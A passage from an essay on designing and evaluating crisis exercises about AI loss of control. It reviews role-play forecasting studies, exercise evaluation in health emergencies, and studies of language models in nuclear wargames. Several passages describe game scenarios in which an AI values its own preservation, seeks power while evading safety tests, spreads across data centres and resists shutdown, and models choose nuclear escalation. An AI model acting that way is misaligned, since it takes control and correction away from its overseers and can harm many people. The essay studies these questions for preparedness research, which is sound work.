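| Acting out the conflict in groups | 352 students | 5 | 61% |
| Thinking about the roles alone | 27 naval postgraduates, 101 forecasts | 9 | 31% |
| Thinking about the roles alone | 103 students, 107 forecasts | 9 | 33% |
| Acting out the conflict in groups | Novices | 9 | 60% |

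Random guesses about the nine conflicts would have been right about 28 per cent of the time, so thinking about the roles hardly helped. Green and Armstrong conclude that a person can't predict a conflict just by thinking hard about it. This is probably because each side's decision depends on a series of offers, refusals and misunderstandings, which one person can't easily work through alone.

When a facilitator asks a room of American advisers what China would do, the advisers are thinking about a role. To get closer to the better method, the organisers would have to give the Chinese role to someone who can refuse an offer and make a counter-demand.

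The original conflicts may have put game theorists at a disadvantage, so Green added three of types they preferred. They did better than before, but over eight conflicts their 101 forecasts were 31 per cent accurate, against 62 per cent for 105 group role-plays. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a review of the earlier study, Armstrong argues that the study's remaining biases favoured game theory. But Armstrong was Green's collaborator, and the two of them ran the main repetitions. A replication by a team with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than another favourable review.

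The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having a role from the benefit of discussion, because the role-players talked in groups while the people who thought about the roles worked alone. Nine conflicts is a small sample, however many students act out each one. Role-playing still got four decisions in ten wrong, even with a short list of possible answers.

The results probably apply best to the human side of a loss-of-control crisis, such as a quarrel between a government and an AI company. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. An organiser can find a former company lawyer to play a company lawyer, but no player will resemble the AI.

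### Whether officials decide differently

In Green and Armstrong's experiment, the naval postgraduates did no better than the undergraduates, but both groups were predicting other people's decisions rather than making their own. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is more useful evidence on how people decide. Kertzer combined 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and members of the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the elites' characteristics, such as education, rather than their expertise.

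This is encouraging for organisers who can't get ministers, but the experiments mostly asked individuals to respond to short texts, not to make decisions in a meeting. A student can also react to the news of a failed shutdown much as an official would and still not know which agency is allowed to enter a private data centre.

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2022) explains how researchers can use wargames as experiments, including how to recruit players and how far to generalise from them. It is mainly a guide to method, so it doesn't settle whether officials differ from students. Lamparth and colleagues, who include Schneider, took their experimental design from it. They recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams.

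Random assignment determined whether teams heard that a new AI-enabled weapon was accurate or less accurate, and whether they heard that its crew was well trained. In the second turn, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate and others a China that wanted to keep the status quo. Only China's posture had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. But a comparison of 24 teams with 24 others can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 60 per cent of teams choosing an action against 20 per cent. The weapon's accuracy may therefore have affected the experts' choices without showing up in the results. No students played, so the game can't show whether students would have chosen differently.

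Officials' reasons may be more valuable than their choices. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that players bring institutional knowledge, unspoken professional beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers, some of which might never come up in an interview. If so, an exercise about what the government is able to do needs officials. An exercise that compares two wordings of a briefing could recruit students for most of its sessions and run a few with officials as a check. This would also make it easier to find enough players, because few officials can spare a day. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to recruit.

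### Who plays the AI

In a loss-of-control exercise, the AI may react to what the players do, so someone has to decide how it reacts. That person needs at least a working theory of the AI's goals. A hurricane exercise doesn't need anyone in this role, because a hurricane doesn't react to the players.

The AI Futures Project usually gives the role to a person. Its *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a facilitated exercise in which people take roles such as the US president, China or the head of a leading AI company. The group offers to run the exercise for others or let them run it themselves. It has also looked for a developer to build an online version in which language models would play the other characters, hoping to reach millions of people.

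In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in one of these sessions. About a dozen people sat around a table, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity.

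Another participant described a session in which the person playing the AI drew its goals from a range of aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. (Misaligned goals conflict with what people want from the AI.) The AI sought power within some ethical limits. In the story, the American companies' safety tests missed this because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The people playing the companies therefore had to act without knowing their own AI's goals, as real companies might.

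This secrecy is a good feature because players who already know the AI's goal don't have to work it out, which took Anthropic weeks in the real incidents of 2026. The organisers can also ask players during the session what they think the goal is, then compare their answers with the card in the debrief.

The odds on the dice are themselves a forecast. Suppose the AI takes over in 90 per cent of sessions when its goals are misaligned and in 10 per cent when they are not. If two-thirds of the possible rolls give a misaligned AI, it will take over in about 63 per cent of sessions:

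(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 10%) ≈ 63%

If only one-third of the rolls do, the figure falls to about 37 per cent, even though nobody has behaved differently. Organisers who use dice should therefore report results separately for each kind of goal.

The other roles in this exercise can matter as much as the AI's. The same participant had played an earlier session in which the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the later session China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the difference to America's greater computing power and influence, which is plausible, but two sessions can't establish it. The briefs also made one government far more alarmed than its real counterpart may be. AI Futures Project says tabletop exercises helped inform *AI 2040*, its plan for an international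 slowdown. A session with an alarmed president can help find flaws in such a plan but can't show whether a real president would adopt it.

A person, a facilitator, a script and a language model bring different assumptions about motives into the game.

| Who plays the AI | Where its goal comes from | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a role brief | A card or a roll of the dice | The AI has a goal that a person can understand and pursue |
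| The facilitator | The facilitator's own theory | That theory is right, and stays the same throughout |
| A script | The designers, if they choose a goal at all | The AI doesn't adapt to what the players do |
| A language model | Its training and its prompt | A present-day model behaves like the AI in the story |

A human player can bargain, lie and surprise the others, but won't be as clever as the AI is supposed to be. Adler acknowledged that his plans were probably all worse than what a superintelligence would come up with. One reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests letting an online audience play the AI together, since a crowd can do more work between turns than any other player, though it might find it hard to keep to one goal. A person also tends to give the AI human reactions, such as resentment or a wish to win. A specific goal can help prevent this.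 In one scenario of the hobby game described in *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the players together act as an AI built to play games, whose score in a new environment depends on expressions of human happiness. They can do great harm pursuing that score without wishing anyone ill.

If the facilitator plays the AI, the organisers need one fewer person, but the facilitator hears every plan the players make. If the AI always anticipates the next shutdown attempt, that may only be because the facilitator overheard the plan. The facilitator may also change the AI's motive to keep the session moving, making it hostile when players relax and willing to talk when they get stuck. Writing the motive on a sealed card beforehand makes it harder to change without noticing.

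A script treats the AI almost like a hurricane, whose course doesn't depend on what the players do. This suits Gruetzemacher's accidental incidents, in which players don't need to consider the AI's goals. It works poorly for an adversarial AI, because an AI that does the same thing whether or not the players have cut its power isn't resisting them.

### Language models as players

Most of the evidence on language models as players comes from games where they played governments rather than a runaway AI. It is still relevant because it concerns how much a few lines of instruction affect what a model does.

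Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, play the same game as the 48 expert teams. Each model wrote out a discussion among six players and then chose actions for them. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The simulated players agreed with each other too readily. The backgrounds and personalities in their role briefs made no significant difference to the results, even when the instructions made them pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths".

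Those models are long out of date, and later ones do seem to use their briefs. In Payne's study, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the profile of the leader it was playing. Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing its "role as aggressor" and a line in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

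The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, both leaders chose from 30 actions, and whoever chose the more escalatory one generally gained territory. A large enough lead won the game. Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne considers this remarkable and somewhat alarming, but it is less surprising given that conceding meant losing territory and losing enough territory meant defeat.

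Payne anticipated the objection that the profiles had steered the models. Each model played both leaders, and the three behaved differently even with the same profiles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much the profiles, the aggressor's role or the rules raised the overall level of violence, because every game included them.

Time limits changed the results too. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of those without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an organiser whose AI player is told when the session ends should expect that to affect its last moves.

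In September 2026, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reported a different result. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let AI players write their own moves. They ran three small tests:

- The players set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
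- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the objectives written into a game, rather than the models' dispositions, cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which contains much about threats and deterrence but little about ending a nuclear crisis or tolerating defeat. League and Dawson say their tests can't decide between these explanations, since each test had only a few runs. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because their players began without specified goals and could make any move.

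Sorting the games by those two differences shows which combination is missing.

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | League and Dawson's first two tests: no war | Not tested |
| The game gives a goal | League and Dawson's third test: nuclear use | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

The third test suggests that models can escalate without a menu. These games don't show whether a menu alone would cause escalation when the players have no assigned goal. The rows also aren't cleanly divided. Payne says the code doesn't spell out a state's ultimate goal, but giving a state the role of aggressor and a territorial route to victory comes close to assigning one.

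League and Dawson propose an experiment to fill the gap. It would run one scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of a model, covering all four combinations. They warn that running one model many times gives a precise measure of that model but doesn't remove its biases. In their Napoleonic games, for instance, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier, presumably because the models were repeating history.

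Two other works from August 2026 don't settle the question because both use fixed options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the prompt's language affects a model's advice. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote nine rounds of escalation in advance, and the model chooses only the final move. The enemy can't retaliate, and a launch wins the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise asks models to pick from a short list of responses to a nuclear crisis.

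An organiser can make the assumptions about a player's goals easier to inspect. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI playing Russia. The AI used weighted priorities meant to reflect Russian strategy, institutions and limits on escalation. The weights are still somebody's judgement, but a critic can change one and run the game again.

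Organisers of a loss-of-control exercise should test different versions of the sentence in the prompt that gives the AI its goal. In the data centre scenario, they could tell the model to finish its repair job, tell it to keep itself running, or give it no goal beyond the situation. They could run each version 50 times before inviting anyone. If the agent fights a shutdown only when told to keep running, the resistance players meet comes from the prompt. If it also fights when told only to finish the repairs, the organisers have learned something about that model, though not necessarily about the more capable AI in their story. They should avoid calling it "a rogue AI" in any version, since that alone may lead the model to imitate rogue AIs from fiction.

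### Roles that nobody plays

Every exercise leaves some actors out, and the players then have to guess how those actors would behave. When the groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency called for cooperation with China, nobody was playing China, so nobody could refuse or ask for something in return. The finding is good evidence of what American advisers would want, but it provides little evidence about whether China would cooperate.

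Players run into obstacles when someone plays the other side. In the AI Futures session with an alarmed China, the Chinese government couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because those partners were afraid to oppose the United States. If all the roles had been Chinese officials, the players might have assumed they had that support.

Leaving out companies has a similar effect. A government team can order the developer to hand over its records, and the developer complies unless an adjudicator thinks to object. A person playing the company might ask for immunity first, or point out that the records are in another country. Without infrastructure operators, a shutdown becomes a single decision instead of 40 separate ones by people with contracts and customers. The public is perhaps the easiest actor to forget. If nobody represents it, keeping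 the incident quiet for a few days seems to have no downside, although AI companies have been planning for a public backlash after a disaster.

Leaving out operators and foreign governments probably makes a response look easier than it would be. But it can also make players too pessimistic, because operators may know a quick way to isolate a site and foreign governments may offer help.

Adding a role for everyone is impractical because more roles produce more actions, and each gets less attention. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, a game with about 40 players, including investors and the Chinese government, whose actions the game master resolves over three rounds. Someone who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise commented that The Endgame taught perhaps as much in an hour and a half as the other did in six hours or more. The same person was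 frustrated that both depended on how quickly the game master could make rulings.

Combining several actors into one role reduces the number of players needed but hides the actors' disagreements. In Adler's session, one person represented the whole AI safety community, whose members disagree about nearly everything. If a single player speaks for "the operators", the group will never see one data centre shut down while a competitor stays open and takes its customers.

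Players can sometimes tell the organisers which role is missing. *Wargaming AGI Development* describes a student wargame in which one side fought on several fronts under separate commands and found that it needed someone to play the Joint Staff, the Pentagon body that coordinates such commands. The organisers hadn't included that role, and the need for it was a useful finding. A facilitator can allow for this by keeping two spare players, who take on whichever actor the group first tries to telephone. If four groups out of five try to call the grid operator within ten minutes, the next version of the exercise should include that role.

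## Whether lessons carry over to real decisions

Suppose an exercise about the 40 data centres ends with a dozen officials agreeing that nobody knows who has the authority to order a private company to cut its power. They write on the feedback form that they learned a great deal. Next year, one of them may handle a real incident better because of the exercise. Their ministry may also settle the legal question in writing, which would help even if all the players had changed jobs. People who say an exercise "worked" could mean any of these things. The feedback forms are weak evidence that anyone later decided better, and even weaker evidence that the ministry changed.

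Evaluators often use the Kirkpatrick model, which divides the effects of training into participants' reactions, their learning, their later behaviour, and the results for their organisation. Research on crisis exercises mostly covers reactions and learning. Much of it comes from medicine and public health, so applying it to AI takes some care.

### What participants report

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more competent and confident, and better understood their own roles and their partners'. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects or a real emergency, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains last.

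*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports a typical result from a pandemic tabletop exercise that several countries used. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were now better prepared for a future health emergency. This shows that participants thought the exercise was worthwhile. But an exercise that taught a false lesson could get the same score, because an official who wrongly believes that a shutdown will work also feels better prepared.

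Participants and organisations don't always agree about the benefits of exercises. In the 2017 review, organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans as a benefit. But *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that participants rated lowest for finding such gaps.

It is hard to say how many studies measured anything beyond self-report, because reviewers seldom count. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, come closest. They sorted 36 studies of health emergency exercises, published up to 2019, by their main type of evidence:

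| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Observers' notes or debriefs | 17 |
| Comparison of participants before and after | 6 |
| Patient data from the exercise | 5 |
| Survey after the exercise | 3 |
| No method given | 5 |

The five studies with patient data and those among the 17 that used observers went beyond self-report. But they measured people's performance during the exercise, not in an emergency a year later.

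*Disaster exercises to prepare hospitals for Mass Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) compared early and later reports among 32 evaluations of exercises for Dutch hospitals' crisis teams. If the teams were learning, the later reports should have listed fewer suggested improvements. The number fell in six categories, rose in six and stayed the same in two, and the study could not establish that anyone had learned. The count is a crude measure, since a stricter evaluator or a harder scenario would also lengthen the list. Learning was also hard to assess because only 30 per cent of the suggested improvements had any link to the exercise's objectives.

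Few people study whether lessons from exercises carry over to real decisions. In *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, Beerens and Tehler (2016) found that researchers often use exercises to investigate other topics and seldom examine the evaluations themselves.

The advice designers get about detail rests on weak evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons about design. Several recommended detailed and highly realistic scenarios, and one suggested naming real people and organisations. This advice comes mainly from participants' feedback and designers' reflections on their own exercises. Only six of the 15 studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that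 participants like realistic scenarios, but they don't show that realism improves later decisions.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

One real emergency followed two exercises closely enough for researchers to look for a connection. In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester tested a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. Exercise Socrates, a week later, ran in real time and gave hospitals 187 simulated casualties from a fictional bombing and shooting at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

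Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to that attack and, in a few cases, to two attacks in London. Of the 86 who replied, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise. They rated their own training higher than the others did, averaging 3.61 against 3.06. But the two groups rated their own performance about equally (4.06 and 3.94), and about nine in ten people in each had been clear about their main role.

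The evidence that the exercises improved the response consists of people's opinions about how they and their organisations did, so it isn't objective, although the researchers call it "strong objective evidence". The exercises may still have helped both groups, despite their similar performance ratings, because staff who had missed the exercises worked that night beside colleagues who had attended. One consultant recalled others saying they were glad of this.

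The interviews are more convincing than the ratings because they identify particular decisions, what people would otherwise have done, and where the ideas came from. One responder had learned from Socrates to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and was certain they had "behaved differently that night" as a result. Others described a one-way system for moving patients, the decision to treat injured parents and children together, and a solution to a blood supply problem that the exercise had exposed. One interviewee said the health services would not have used the casualty plan, which was still under development, without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. The interviews still rely on memory, and the 21 interviewees had volunteered to take part.

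The results are less encouraging for tabletop exercises. Of the 20 respondents who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response. Of the five who had attended only Elsa, two said so. Five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison is not quite fair, because Elsa was mainly for commanders and most respondents had hands-on roles. But hospital staff may well get more from carrying out a plan under time pressure than from discussing it.

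Manchester was also a favourable case. The exercises had taken place only two months earlier, and responders noticed how close the casualty numbers in Socrates were to the real ones. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing the role's tasks, and then "worked like clockwork", but doubted whether it would have gone as well six months after the training. Organisers of an AI exercise can't count on a real incident happening so soon afterwards or resembling the exercise so closely. Their players will have to recognise that a lesson applies to a crisis with a different cause, in different places and with a different kind of AI.

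### How realistic training has to be

Medical schools have tested whether realism helps people learn, because an advanced mannequin can cost close to six figures, while a simple model of one body part costs far less. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared the two kinds of simulator. The trainees learned to interpret heart and lung sounds, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds were better than no training. Trainees who used the realistic simulators did only 1 to 2 per cent better on average than those who used the simple ones, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference.

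Too much complexity can hinder learning. *Thrive or overload?* reports an experiment in which novices practised either a simple or a complex version of a lumbar puncture, a procedure where a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back. Those who practised the simple version learned and retained the procedure better. On a later, harder task, the two groups performed about equally well overall, though the simple-practice group made fewer mistakes in keeping the equipment sterile.

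Despite these results, not every crude imitation will do. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues, 2014) proposes dropping the word "fidelity" because it covers both physical resemblance (how much a simulator looks and feels like a patient) and functional task alignment (how far the trainee has to do the same things as in the real job). The paper advises teachers to worry less about resemblance and more about alignment.

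Exercise Socrates illustrates the difference. It used the Emergo Train System, in which whiteboards stand for hospital departments and small symbols stand for patients. Each symbol carries details of the patient's injuries and treatment time, and staff have to decide where to send patients before beds and surgeons run out, even though the setup looks nothing like a hospital. Ratwatte and colleagues found that exercises of this type had much the same benefits as live ones, which may involve volunteers with fake wounds. They compared results across separate studies whose quality they did not assess, so the similarity is only suggestive. British health authorities have been less convinced, and since 2016 hospitals can no longer count an Emergo session as the live exercise they must hold every three years.

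In the data centre scenario, physical resemblance would come from a realistic operations room, a mock television bulletin and a convincing logo for the AI company. A faithful structure of decisions would come from conditions such as these:

- each operator has to agree separately to a shutdown;
- reports that a shutdown has worked arrive late and are sometimes wrong;
- engineers sent to one site are not available for another;
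- some harms, such as deaths in a hospital without power, can't be undone.

Players could practise all of this with index cards, so a team that can afford only one of a film crew and a second designer should probably hire the designer.

The medical evidence applies only partly here, because teachers know what a correct lumbar puncture involves and can check whether a simple model requires the right steps. Nobody has managed a worldwide loss of control, so a designer can copy the look of a crisis room accurately but has to guess which decisions will matter. If the guess is wrong, players may become skilled at the wrong task. A sensible precaution is to build the exercise around decisions that would arise under several theories about the AI, such as who may disconnect a company's computers and how quickly.

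Military training offers a small test of an abstract game. In *The Effect of Simple Role-Playing Games on the Wargaming Step* (McConnell, Gerges and colleagues, 2018), 32 officers at a US Army staff college played the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel before an ordinary planning exercise, while another 79 did only the planning exercise. All of them then took a two-part quiz on the military situation, which two of the researchers marked. One marker found that the Kriegsspiel players did significantly better on one question in each part, but the other found no significant differences. The two questions where the first marker found a difference were about the officers' own side, whereas the researchers had hoped the game would help officers anticipate threats and opportunities.

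With so many questions, one or two significant differences could easily be luck. If the game made no difference, six independent questions would produce at least one "significant" result about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Faculty observers did judge that the Kriegsspiel groups spotted more opportunities in the planning exercise itself, but the players came from two classes that may already have differed from the others.

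### Comparing two cases before meeting a third

People often fail to use what they know because a new problem doesn't remind them of the old one. In experiments by the psychologist Brian Ross, students learned a principle of probability from a problem about the weather. 73 per cent applied the principle when the test problem was also about the weather, compared with 43 per cent when it was about golf. Officials who have rehearsed an AI escaping from data centres could similarly fail to apply what they learned when a bank's trading agents start to misbehave.

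Dedre Gentner and other psychologists have studied a quick way to help lessons carry over, in which people compare two examples and say what they have in common. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner tested it on business students and sales managers in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003). Pairs of participants spent about 20 minutes on two short stories, one about a merchant and a buyer arguing over a shipment and one about two brothers who had inherited a farm. In both stories, the parties disagreed about the future and solved the problem with a contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on what later happens. Some pairs compared the stories, and others analysed each one separately. The pairs then negotiated a deal that looked nothing like either story but in which a contingent contract would help.

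| Training | Negotiations that used a contingent contract | Average value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the two stories | 24 of 60 (40%) | $4.76 million |
| Analysed them separately | 8 of 37 (22%) | $4.28 million |
| None | 50 of 213 (23%) | $4.19 million |

Studying two good examples one at a time did no better than having no training. The participants' written answers suggest why. Raters found the general principle in 55 per cent of the reports they examined from pairs who had compared the stories, against 32 per cent of those from the rest. The difference between 40 and 22 per cent was not quite statistically significant (p = .06), partly because the groups were small. A study would need about 103 negotiations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. In earlier experiments, in which people studied alone, the figures were 58 and 24 per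 cent.

An AI exercise could use this method without getting longer by giving players two one-page scenarios instead of one ten-page scenario. In the first, a repair agent has spread to 40 data centres. In the second, a hospital group's scheduling agents have begun to override staff, and the supplier is asking for more time before anyone switches them off. The facilitator asks what the two have in common. Players might notice that in both cases the company with the best information also has a reason to delay. They then face a third crisis, perhaps in a port, and the organisers see whether anyone looks for a source of information other than the supplier.

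This gives designers a reason to prefer two sparse scenarios to one rich one when the aim is teaching. But the negotiators were learning a strategy that experts already knew to be good, and they used it within the same session. Comparing cases also helps people learn any pattern the cases share, including one the designers put there by accident. If the AI in both scenarios survives every attempt to shut it down, players will readily conclude that shutdowns fail. At least one feature of the AI that players might generalize from should therefore differ between the scenarios.

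### What a debrief adds

During play, people are too busy to examine their own reasoning, so much of the learning has to happen afterwards. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. This is a good reason to reserve time for a debrief rather than let the last inject use it up.

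The figure may not carry over fully to loss of control. After a resuscitation drill, the instructor can compare what the team did with what it should have done, but after an AI exercise usually nobody can say what the right decision was. The players may not know whether their plan would have worked. The debrief can still examine how they reached the decision. The facilitator could ask when the group first assumed that the agent was hostile, who had doubts and kept quiet, and which piece of information would have changed the plan.

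Such a discussion can lead to what researchers on organisational learning call single-loop learning, in which people correct a procedure, or double-loop learning, in which they also question the assumptions and policies behind it. If the players couldn't reach the operator of a data centre at night, a single-loop response would be to find a better telephone number, while a double-loop response would also ask why the government's plan depends on a private company answering the telephone. Skryabina and colleagues note in their Manchester study that organisations often miss the chance for double-loop learning, partly because of weak management.

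Chambers and colleagues describe "hot" debriefs, held immediately after an exercise, and "cold" ones, held a few weeks later. In a hot debrief, participants can explain their decisions before they forget their reasons or tidy them up. By the time of a cold debrief, they have had a chance to try using the lesson at work. For example, an official who promised to find out who can order a shutdown may have discovered that three departments each think it is another's job. In one of the studies Chambers and colleagues reviewed, agencies held a conference after their exercises and agreed on a regional improvement plan. That is probably more useful than a longer feedback form, because a plan can assign each task to someone with the power to do it.

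### Warnings that governments already had

*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that a pandemic exercise is effective only if somebody carries out its recommendations. When an institution handles a disaster badly after an exercise, critics tend to blame the exercise. One can test this by imagining that the institution had acted on every lesson. If it would still have been badly prepared, the scenario was probably too narrow, but if it would have coped much better, the scenario was adequate and the follow-up failed.

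US officials largely failed to act on the lessons of the SIGMA games on Vietnam. In September 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran SIGMA II-64, whose senior participants included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the air force, General Curtis LeMay. In the game, the United States bombed North Vietnam, Hanoi kept supporting the insurgency in the South, and Washington committed more and more ground troops. The real bombing campaign began six months later, with much the same result. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) describes how little the game changed policy.

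Changing the amount of detail in the scenario would hardly have helped. Officials who disliked the result had a reasonable basis for doubting it, because it depended on other participants' judgement of how much bombing North Vietnam would endure, and nobody could have proved that judgement right in 1964. If the organisers had set out that assumption and the reasons for it, the sceptics would at least have had to say what they thought was wrong with it.

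Hurricane Pam was a more detailed exercise. In July 2004, emergency officials met in Louisiana to plan for an invented storm that would flood New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and more than 60,000 people died, whereas in reality the levees broke and Katrina killed about 1,800 people. These errors did little harm to the planning, since a flooded city with tens of thousands of stranded residents needs boats, buses, shelters and doctors in either case, and the exercise had identified those needs. A US House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had not finished acting on the lessons, and the resulting plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived.

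Pam's one fault of scope was that its participants concentrated on the days after the storm and put off the question of how people without cars would get out before it. The scenario described the flood in great detail but gave too little detail about the evacuation, where an early decision could have saved the most trouble.

British pandemic exercises show both kinds of failure. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated a severe influenza pandemic, starting in its seventh week. By then the virus was everywhere, so participants practised coping with the sick and the dead and had little reason to discuss how to slow the spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and criticised the national influenza strategy for paying too little attention to prevention. The scenario was too specific, but starting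 it a few weeks earlier might have helped more than choosing a different virus. AI exercises that begin with agents already spread around the world risk the same mistake.

Yet Cygnus also exposed problems that any severe pandemic would have caused, such as the strain on social care. By June 2020, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons, according to the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. Some of the staff who might have dealt with the rest had moved to preparing for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal.

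In February 2016, the British government's Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Participants raised the need for plans on quarantine and protective equipment. The scenario was so close to the later pandemic that the choice of disease can't explain the lack of preparation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each major exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, which would at least make it clear when they had not acted.

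These exercises are famous because their warnings came true. Nobody keeps a list of exercises that warned of disasters that never came, so a few famous cases can't show how often a government should change its plans after a game. Organisers can also draw a confident lesson that the play doesn't support, as in Millennium Challenge 2002, where controllers refloated a fleet that had been sunk during the game.

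### Follow-up from AI exercises

Participants' own accounts of what they learned are the easiest evidence to find in the AI field. Steven Adler, for instance, wrote that playing the AI in a crisis simulation had changed his thinking about AI risk. He was already a specialist in AI safety, so the session must have offered him more than an introduction to the subject, but a change in thinking doesn't show that a participant will make better decisions.

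Intelligence Rising could provide evidence from many more people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching game, so what participants do afterwards is a natural measure of its success. In 2025 they said forthcoming work would evaluate the game's effect on players. The lessons they had published by then came from the facilitators, who can report which stories recur but not what officials did differently when they returned to work.

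RAND's European exercises on the misuse of FlowGPT produced priorities that could be checked later. Shamir and colleagues report that officials wanted agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, because without them they had spent time debating what they were facing. They also wanted a review of how exposed critical infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks, and advice ready for the organisations most at risk. They saw public funding and procurement as ways to make developers share more information. A year after the exercises, a researcher could ask the German, Dutch and French governments whether a written threshold exists, when they adopted it, and whether the people who drafted it had taken part in the exercises.

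Even a new threshold would not prove that the exercise had worked, because the incidents of 2026 gave every government reasons to write one. The researcher would want to see a draft from before the session, the version that followed, and some record of why it changed. Looking at similar countries that held no exercise would also help, though three governments are too few for a statistical comparison.

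AI Futures Project changed its policy priorities after finding a gap in its own scenario. But its staff found the gap while writing a story, not playing an exercise, and they could change the priorities themselves. An official who finds a similar gap in an exercise has to persuade a department to act on it.

Companies are better placed than governments to find out whether rehearsals help, because they have had more incidents. OpenAI holds preparedness exercises and publishes reports on its agents' misbehaviour. It could compare how quickly teams reported problems with and without rehearsal. The teams would differ in other ways, since a company probably rehearses most with those that face the greatest risks. But staff could also say, as the responders in Manchester did, which decision they would have made differently without the exercise.

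A more rigorous test would randomly assign about 200 officials, half to play in the spring and half in the autumn. In the summer, all of them would respond to a short written crisis scenario that looked nothing like the exercise, and raters who did not know who had played would score the responses. With groups of that size, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 40 and 22 per cent in the negotiation study. The raters might check whether an official asks who has the authority to order a shutdown, or looks for evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The organisers would have to agree on those criteria before the first session, and they would need a better reason for choosing them than that the exercise taught those behaviours.
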